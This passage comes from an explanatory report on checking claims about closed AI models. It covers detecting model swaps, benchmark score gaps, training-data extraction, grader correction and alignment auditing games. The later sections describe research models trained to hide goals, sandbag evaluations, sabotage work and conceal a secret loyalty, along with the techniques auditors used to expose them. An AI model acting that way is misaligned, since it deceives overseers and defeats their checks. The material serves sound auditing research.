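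The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without the providers' records, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 were changes to a model rather than to software or hardware.

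This method depends on cheap requests and on token probabilities, which developers have been withdrawing. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues avoids the first problem by using prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, rounding and other small computing differences make it alternate between them. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model keeps giving the same answer.

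The researchers monitored each endpoint with up to five such prompts. Once a day, they sent each prompt three times in a single batch. Suppose an unchanged model picks each of the two tied tokens half the time. The three answers to one prompt will all match with a probability of 1 in 4, and this will happen on all five prompts with a probability of 1 in 1,024. A batch in which every prompt gets three matching answers is therefore good evidence of a change.

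Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The changelog also lists a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model, which may relate to two more of the changes, but those were on other providers' endpoints.

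Checking every day creates the repeated-testing problem described earlier. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this by accumulating evidence similarly to the betting test, using a fixed set of prompts that works for any endpoint. An evaluator can run such a check before, during and after a long evaluation. If the result is stable, the scores probably came from the same system, even if its identity remains unknown.

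### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn found this out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local proxy server and reading the model's identifier in a request. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery. VentureBeat's account is more convincing because it explains how Fynn identified the model.

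Cursor confirmed the finding. Its co-founder Aman Sanger said that not naming the base model was "a miss" and promised to name the base for the next model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, wrote in a post reproduced by Dataconomy that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model. Kimi said on X, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that Cursor had access through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work.

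A two-sample test would probably not have uncovered this. Cursor's extra training changed the model's answers, so the test would have shown a difference from the public Kimi weights. Gao and colleagues could often detect fine-tuning after only 42 training steps. Equality tests can show whether two models are the same, but not whether one was built from the other. Fynn traced the model to Kimi through an identifier that Cursor had left visible, and Cursor confirmed the link. Outsiders still have only the company's word for Robinson's estimate of one quarter.

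### What to match when re-running a score

Even an evaluator who has the right model can get a different score from the developer's. To repeat a published result, the evaluator needs to match:

- the model version, including any difference between a preview and the released product;
- the prompt, with any standing instructions and worked examples;
- the tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code;
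- the compute budget, meaning how long the model may reason and how much computing power it may use;
- the number of attempts at each problem, and how they combine into one score;
- the exact set of problems;
- the grader, and its rules for incomplete or badly formatted answers.

A difference in any one of these can change the score a lot. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it gets eight independent attempts and one success is enough, its chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Both scores are accurate, but only the 10% describes what a user who asks once can expect.

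### The FrontierMath scores of o3

FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of them. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3 and measured about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) described this as worse performance than OpenAI had originally stated.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Epoch AI's private problem set from February 2025 has 290 problems, according to notes on the benchmark that Our World in Data reproduces. A score of 10% on that set is 29 correct answers, with a 95% margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way. Suppose OpenAI's run also covered 290 problems and that both systems had the same true ability. The best estimate of their common score is 17.5%, and the standard error of the difference is

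√(0.175 × 0.825 × (1/290 + 1/290)) ≈ 0.032.

The observed difference of 15 percentage points is almost five standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 500,000 comparisons. If OpenAI had used only 100 problems, the probability would still be below 1 in 1,000. These calculations treat the problems as two independent random samples. If the two runs shared many problems, differences in difficulty would cancel out, and chance would be even less likely to produce a difference this large.

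More computing power is the best-supported explanation, because OpenAI mentioned it before any dispute arose. When Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the 25% result, he said it came from internal tests with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power while answering. According to a report republished by BusinessGhana, 25% was probably an upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the public one. Chen also compared this internal, high-compute result with scores below 2% for "all offerings out there", which were products already on sale.

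The difference in model version may also have contributed. Only OpenAI could separate its effect from that of computing power, by running the December version on the released model's computing budget or the released model on the December budget.

A different set of problems could explain the whole gap only under narrow conditions. Suppose the December problems were all among the later 290, and the released model would have given the same answers in both runs. It solved about 29 problems in total, which is 25% of 116. The December set could therefore have had at most 116 problems, and a set of that size would have had to include every problem the model solved.

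OpenAI's smaller o3-mini shows a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI measured 11%. If each score came from 290 problems, the gap would be more than six standard errors. A second large gap in the same direction makes it less likely that something specific to o3 fully explains the first. It suggests a lasting difference in how the two organisations ran the test, such as the compute budget, the tools or the choice of problems.

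### OpenAI's funding of and access to FrontierMath

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems. It has access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI could not disclose OpenAI's involvement without its permission, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and that it had verbally agreed not to train on them.

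This access weakens OpenAI's score as independent evidence, because the company could have adjusted its prompts and tools to the problems even without training on them. But the access does not explain the gap well. OpenAI also made the released o3, so if test questions had leaked into that model's training, its score in Epoch AI's run would probably have risen too.

The holdout set of 50 problems, whose solutions OpenAI lacks, allows a direct check. If a model does much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, that access may have helped. But a model with a true score of 10% would solve about five of the 50, give or take two, so only a very large advantage would show up. OpenAI also has the statements of these 50 problems, so the set does not rule out every kind of preparation.

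Few others could settle the dispute by repeating the test. Epoch AI may evaluate any model on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it cannot share the questions and answers without OpenAI's written permission. The two scores are still compatible, because OpenAI tested an unreleased configuration with a large compute budget and Epoch AI tested the released model. Customers deciding whether to buy access to o3 needed Epoch AI's score.

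## Building a substitute for the missing ground truth

Epoch AI could grade o3 on FrontierMath without OpenAI's help because the benchmark has an answer key. Most claims about closed systems can't be checked this way, so evaluators have to build a proxy for the ground truth. They can search public web text in place of a secret training set, compare a model with its competitors when nobody can define the right answer, or use fallible graders and correct for their errors.

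### Web text in place of the training data

Developers train language models largely on public web pages, so evaluators can search the web for passages that a model may have memorized. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this with output from ChatGPT, whose training data OpenAI had not disclosed.

The researchers merged four public datasets for training language models (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into a reference corpus of about nine terabytes of text. They built a searchable index of the corpus and searched it for ChatGPT's output. They counted a passage as training data if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the corpus exactly, excluding trivial matches such as lists of numbers.

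The researchers set the minimum match length at 50 tokens to exclude coincidental overlaps. News articles written after RedPajama was compiled cannot have been copied into it, and the longest overlap they found with such articles, apart from direct quotations, was 25 tokens. They doubled that figure to be safe. With this threshold, they identified more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data in ChatGPT's output.

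Checking outputs against a corpus like this misses any training text the corpus does not contain. To estimate how much, Nasr and colleagues took 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, split them into 50-token pieces and searched Google for each piece by hand. They found 150 of the outputs on the web, but only 70 in the corpus. If the 70 were all among the 150, the corpus search found about 47% of what the web search found, give or take 8 percentage points. Part of the gap may be because the manual search also accepted near-verbatim copies. Neither method could find text that OpenAI had licensed privately or that had disappeared from the web.

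The researchers also tried to estimate the missing share from the corpus alone. They measured how the number of matches fell as they shrank the corpus, and a 200-gigabyte sample produced slightly under 20% of the full corpus's matches. Extrapolating upward suggested that doubling the corpus would produce about 20% more matches, but the manual search found more than twice as many. The extrapolation relied on new text resembling the text already collected, so it could not show what kinds of text the corpus lacked.

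Reference corpora have since grown. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text and opened the index to the public through a website and an API, which can count how often a phrase occurs within seconds. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that also finds passages with substituted, added or missing words. If the evaluator already suspects a particular book, that book can be the reference. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) allows small differences from the book's text but counts only long matching passages, and acknowledges that this will miss some real copying.

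Even a long match between a model's output and a document may not show that the exact document was in the training set. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained the models again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Many had survived in the data as near-copies or fragments, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

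Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that near-copies should count as training data because the model has seen the content. Their definition is more useful for a copyright or privacy dispute, but a match does not show which copy the developer used.

### Other models in place of a standard for behaviour

No corpus can settle whether a chatbot is too evasive about politics. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoid the need for a correct answer by measuring how far a model departs from its competitors. They use "proprietary alignment" for behaviour that a provider shapes to suit its own objectives, such as avoiding criticism of itself. Their procedure has five steps:

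1. Choose a target model, perhaps because of press reports about its behaviour.
2. Choose baseline models from different companies, with different designs. They do not have to be unbiased.
3. Choose a domain in which the target might behave differently, and write questions about it. The researchers had GPT-4o write theirs.
4. Put the same questions to every model and measure how much the target's answers deviate.
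5. Test whether the deviation could be due to the choice of questions, and repeat the audit in a domain where none is expected.

They measured deviation in two ways. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers averaged the distances between the target's answer and the others. Separately, a grader model scored each answer from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (censorship or refusal). The deviation on question *i* is

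*dᵢ* = target's score − median of the other models' scores,

and the median of *dᵢ* over all questions summarises the audit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the grading and were not on the panel.

The researchers compared eight systems, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that they tested on both DeepSeek's own service and Amazon's. They also tested Meta's chatbot and the open-weight Llama 4 model behind it. In the table, higher numbers mean more deviation, and the last column shows how much further the target deviated than the baselines.

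| Questions | Target | Average distance, target / baselines | Gap on the 10-point scale, by grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on sensitive Chinese topics | DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's service | 0.056 / 0.023 | 6 and 7 |
| 100 on sensitive US topics | DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's service | 0.030 / 0.028 | 0 and 0 |
| 50 on Meta | Meta's chatbot | 0.052 / 0.027 | 2.75 and 2.5 |

The differences were statistically significant on Chinese topics and on Meta, but not on US topics. DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon's service and the open-weight Llama 4 did not stand out in either domain. The significance tests treat the questions as a random sample, so they show that similar questions would probably give a similar gap against this panel, but not that another panel would. Most of the baselines came from Western companies, and the paper acknowledges that Eastern ones could have changed the results.

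Comparing a target model with a panel of other models cannot reveal a bias they all share, because subtracting the panel's score from the target's removes it. If every model scores 6 for evasiveness, the deviation is 6 − 6 = 0, the same as if every model scored 1. If every model in the panel scores 6 and an honest target scores 1, the target is the outlier. An evaluator could look at the raw scores before subtracting, but the grader that assigns them is also a language model and may have the same bias.

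Models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did highly accurate models from different companies. A panel of the best models may therefore be less diverse than it appears, even if each model comes from a different company.

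Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. This helps explain why two models agree, but a tempting wrong answer can still mislead a panel.

Deviation also does not show intent. Arbabi and Kerschbaum define proprietary alignment by the provider's objectives, but they measure only answers and say their method cannot determine whether a deviation is intentional. If DeepSeek's service and Amazon's run the same weights, the contrast between them suggests that the evasiveness comes from something DeepSeek adds to its own service. This could be a deliberate policy, a legal obligation or a filter that blocks more than its designers intended. To tell these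 apart, an evaluator would need outside-the-box evidence, such as the service's standing instructions or internal messages.

### Correcting for graders that make mistakes

An evaluator with thousands of answers to label usually relies on a model or hired graders, and both make mistakes. The evaluator can correct the total without knowing which labels are wrong.

Suppose a developer claims that at most 5% of its model's answers to a certain kind of request are harmful. A grader marks 120 of 1,000 answers, or 12%, as harmful. The grader's sensitivity is 0.90, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful answers, and its specificity is 0.95, meaning that it passes 95% of harmless ones. The flagged answers are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

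observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 ≈ 8.2%.

Of the 1,000 answers, about 82 are harmful, and the grader catches 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 harmless answers, for a total of 120 flagged. The grader's error rate on harmless answers is only half its error rate on harmful ones, but there are so many more harmless answers that it wrongly flags more answers than it misses, which makes the raw rate too high.

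Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders and add the uncertainty in the grader's own error rates. People have to estimate those rates by labelling a calibration set, a sample of answers that the grader also labels. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

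[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* answers, *θ* is the corrected rate, and *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains *m*₁ harmful answers and *m*₀ harmless ones. The intervals below extend 1.96 standard errors either way, and the last row assumes 100 calibration answers of each kind.

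| Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw rate of 12% | 10.0% to 14.0% |
| Corrected rate of 8.2%, with the grader's error rates known exactly | 5.9% to 10.6% |
| Corrected rate of 8.2%, with the error rates estimated from 200 labels | 3.0% to 13.5% |

The first two intervals would refute the developer's claim of at most 5%, but the last would not. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjustment for small samples, which gives 1.5% to 12.8% here.

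Nearly four-fifths of the variance in the last row comes from uncertainty about the specificity. For these numbers, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels gives about five harmless calibration answers for each harmful one. With that split, 200 labels would narrow the simpler interval to between 3.8% and 12.6%. The evaluator would need about 570 labels to exclude 5% from the interval.

It might be better to skip the grader. If people labelled a random 200 of the 1,000 answers and found the same 8.2%, the margin of error would be about 3.8 percentage points, compared with at least 4.4 for the grader calibrated with 200 labels. Lee and colleagues found that human labels alone gave lower variance than any of seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. On an easier benchmark, a model grader gave lower variance than human labels alone.

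The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the calibration set and on the answers under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but grading by Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval that excluded zero. The grader was much less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's.

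Fiedler therefore recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model graded. This value is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides by it, so when it is near zero, small mistakes in the error rates cause large errors in the corrected result. With Mistral Large as the grader, the value was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

Graders may be least reliable when they find no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate unless independent human labels show how many failures the grader misses. If those labels show that it catches one failure in five, the 95% upper limit after 3,000 answers without a flag is about 0.5%, five times the limit for a perfect grader. Human labels can also be wrong, and the correction will not account for failures that both people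 and the grader overlook.

### Testing a proxy before relying on it

**Known positives** show whether a proxy can detect what it is meant to detect. Arbabi and Kerschbaum created known positives by fine-tuning a small Llama model on a mixture of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, which made it a simple planted-flaw model. The measured deviation rose as DeepSeek's share of the mixture increased from 25% to 100%. This is good evidence that the method responds to DeepSeek's kind of evasiveness, which it had already detected, but weaker evidence that it would detect a subtler slant. To test a reference corpus, an evaluator could take passages from the published training data of an open model and count how many the corpus contains. Evaluators may be unable to check an estimate of an undisclosed quantity in this way until the developer publishes the figure.

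Researchers can use **known negatives**, cases where the thing being tested for is known to be absent, to measure how often a proxy gives a false positive. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. The model correctly completed the next 10 tokens of about 7.5% of passages it had trained on, and of about 1.8% of comparable passages it had not. Roughly 24% of the apparent memorisation was therefore text that the model could predict without having seen it.

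Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a test. The evaluator collects control texts that match the suspect text in source, format and length but that the model cannot have seen, such as articles written after its training ended. Every text gets a score for how readily the model reproduces it, and the p-value is

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect text) / (number of controls + 1).

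A text that outscores all 99 controls has a p-value of 0.01, but with only nine controls the p-value can't fall below 0.1. A text that does not stand out may still have been in the training data.

Even carefully chosen controls can mislead. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* that 7% to 15% of the text in chatbots' ordinary answers consisted of strings of 50 or more characters that also appeared on the web. As a control, they checked human writing posted after the models' training ended. Half or more of the human texts had no such overlap, but the average for film reviews was over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that people often repeat 50-character strings by chance.

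A second proxy helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two tests that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time will both do so only 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time if they are not. Arbabi and Kerschbaum treated each of their eight systems in turn as the target. On US topics, their embedding measure flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot, but neither of their two graders did, and they attributed the flags to differences in style. The graders were a useful check on the embeddings, but both methods used the same answers and the same panel, so neither could correct for a bias that the panel shared.

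Adding more language models may provide little independent evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, using the earlier correction for repeated templates. Nasr and colleagues' manual web search was a better second proxy for their corpus because it could find pages missing from the four datasets.

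## Trying audit methods on models with planted flaws

An evaluator can test a whole audit the same way as a single proxy, by trying it on a case with a known answer. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, give it to auditors who do not know what the flaw is, and see whether they find it. Researchers call this exercise an auditing game and the model with the planted flaw a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. The auditors' success rate is a proxy for how often the same methods would find a flaw that nobody planted.

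### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude to please its reward model, a second model that scores answers during training in place of human judges. A model with this goal gives whatever answers the reward model prefers, even if users would not want them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the researchers planted the goal, and repeat the procedure with some changes on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. It has three stages:

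1. Train the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, one was a preference for recipes that include chocolate.
2. Train the model to exploit these biases in its answers. The researchers left five biases out of this stage, to check whether the model had learned a general goal or only a list of habits.
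3. Train the model not to reveal the goal when people ask about it.

One of the invented biases was a very low score for any admission that flawed training might affect a model's behaviour. Hiding the goal was therefore another way to score well with the reward model.

Four teams then spent a few days investigating the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth had only API access and failed despite extensive efforts, as VentureBeat reports.

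The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable topic. According to the United Nations University's summary, *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, these features helped auditors find the training documents about reward-model biases. Semantic search, which matches meanings instead of exact words, led to the same documents only some of the time.

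The game is weak evidence about whether access matters, because only four teams played. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, that team would be the API team a quarter of the time. The other three teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show which they needed. The data probably mattered a great deal, because it included documents that described the flaw in plain language. If a flaw arose by accident, the training data might not contain such documents.

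Some techniques that don't require access to the model's weights also revealed the goal. The researchers had trained the model to hide the goal when answering as an assistant, but not when writing the user's side of a conversation. When they made it write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples contained information about the biases. When they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant's odd behaviour, 11.4% did. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 user messages or 25 third-person descriptions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing sample. An auditor can't use either technique through an ordinary chat window.

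Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues sampled the Llama replication 100 times with each technique, and both almost never worked. Chance cannot plausibly explain the drop for the technique that had previously worked 11.4% of the time. But the user-message technique's earlier success rate was only 1.2%, and at that rate there is about a 30% chance that 100 samples would contain nothing revealing, so it may have been no less effective than before.

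### Games that include unflawed models

Anthropic's auditing game had only one model, which was flawed, so it could not measure false positives. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners included unflawed models in a game about sandbagging, or hiding an ability during tests. One team prepared five models and another tried to identify the sandbaggers (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025).

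Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation. The other three models were benign, but two of them had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third, Yew, was a small model with inactive layers added to make it look bigger.

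After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged Oak, which was flawed, but also flagged all three benign models. They wrote that Cedar, the other flawed model, was the only one that should be deployed. They gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging, but it was simply a weak model. The auditors had access to the models' weights throughout. Probes of the models' activations would have led to somewhat better predictions, but the auditors did not trust the probes enough to use them that way.

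The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models. They now classified two of the five correctly, Cedar and one benign model, but changed their minds about Oak. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the hidden ability in both sandbaggers, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges. The same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

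Anthropic had much better results with flaws that the models did not hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), the company trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign variants. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, and a researcher had two hours to review the results.

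The researcher classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve once in 32 tries. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores. Treutlein and colleagues warn that sabotage resembling honest mistakes would be much harder to detect.

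### Automated auditors and AuditBench

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure its success rate over many runs. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. It found the hidden goal from the Marks game in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. At 13% per run, at least one of four independent runs would succeed about 43% of the time. Much of the remaining difficulty may therefore be in recognising the right answer among the wrong ones.

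Anthropic also built an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding many probing conversations at once. Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its runs distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This task is easier because the agent is told what to look for.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws, such as flattery, inventing citations, secretly favouring Russia's interests, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The researchers planted each flaw in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

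An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows selected results. "Batches" means another model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

| Tools | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
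| Chat, plus batches of answers whose opening words the auditor supplies | Black-box, with control of how the answer starts | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus batches of model-written user messages | Black-box, with control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the model to continue | Black-box, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations intended to make the model honest | White-box | 22.3% |

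The best tools were black-box. This result seems to conflict with the Marks game, which may be because the successful human teams there had the training data and AuditBench's agent did not. The three best tools also require more control over the prompt than a chat product offers, so an outsider limited to ordinary chat is closer to the 35.5% row.

Five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that agents often ignored a useful tool or followed misleading evidence from it. For instance, "honest" versions of the models produced confessions to flaws they did not have.

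How the researchers planted a flaw affected the results about as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The kind of flaw mattered even more. Using only chat, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model it found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16.

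Flaws that appear only in rare situations are harder still. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen to encourage extreme actions that favour one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition. The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, collecting 30 responses with each:

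- When the prompts reflected no knowledge of the politician, none of the responses revealed the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it.
- When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result was 17%, or 5 of 30 responses.
- When the auditor knew both, automated conversations produced the behaviour in 40% of trials on the smallest trained model, but also in 70% of trials on the same model without the training.

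These rates are per response or conversation, so they can't be compared with AuditBench's rates, which are per investigation. An auditor who saw five suspicious responses out of 30 would probably investigate further. The 70% rate on the untrained model shows that an auditor who knows exactly what to look for can write prompts that produce the suspicious behavior in a model without the flaw.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

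A planted flaw may be unusually easy to find because training on a narrow subject leaves traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The researchers used different training methods but adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

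The researchers then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirks by imitating the first models' answers. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. These models have only about a billion weights, so the exact rates may not apply to frontier systems. But the results show that models can behave alike and still differ greatly in how easily auditors find the cause.

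Planting a flaw can also damage the model, making the flaw harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models from the same collection using the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It revealed more about the planted flaw in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on an undamaged one.

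Models trained to hide their abilities may also differ from models that learn to do so on their own. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in their chain of thought. If a model developed this behavior without such training, its chain of thought might reveal the plan, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did much worse on new kinds of lies, which is another reason not to assume that success on planted examples will carry over.

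The auditors' expectations also differ from those in a real audit. Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, and the agent must make ten guesses, so it never has to decide whether a flaw exists. Auditors in a game may keep looking until something seems suspicious, which could partly explain the false alarms in the sandbagging game, whereas real auditors may stop too early if they expect a clean result.

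Most of these experiments use open-weight models, which allow methods that outsiders cannot use on closed ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, for example, uses AuditBench to test two methods that compare a flawed model with a reference model. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results from such comparisons but note that many frontier models have no natural reference model. Closed models may also respond differently to the same technique, as the Llama replication of the Marks game suggests.

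### What "nothing found" is worth

Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors look for a hidden goal and fail to find one, "that will provide some assurance". How much depends on three numbers: the probability of a flaw before the audit (the prior), the detection rate *d*, and the false positive rate *f*. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a flaw after a clean audit = prior odds × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*).

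Suppose the prior probability of a flaw is 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9. If the auditors never raise a false alarm and have AuditBench's best detection rate of 58.0%, a clean audit multiplies the odds by 0.42, which lowers the probability to 4.5%. The table gives the probability after a clean audit for other cases, also assuming no false alarms.

| Detection rate | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
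|---|---|---|---|
| 22.2% (AuditBench's hardest models) | 0.8% | 8.0% | 43.8% |
| 35.5% (chat only) | 0.6% | 6.7% | 39.2% |
| 58.0% (AuditBench's best tool) | 0.4% | 4.5% | 29.6% |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 0.05% | 0.6% | 4.8% |

Two people who start with priors of 1% and 50% that a model has a flaw will still disagree widely after an audit with any of the detection rates that AuditBench's agent achieved. Nobody knows the right prior for a frontier model, and it depends on how broadly the auditor defines a flaw. Almost every model has some behaviour that its developer did not intend, but a secret loyalty to one politician is probably rare.

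False alarms make a clean audit less reassuring, because fewer unflawed models pass. If the auditors in the 10% example flag half of all unflawed models, the probability that a model is flawed after a clean audit is 8.5% instead of 4.5%. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the only model that passed was a sandbagger.

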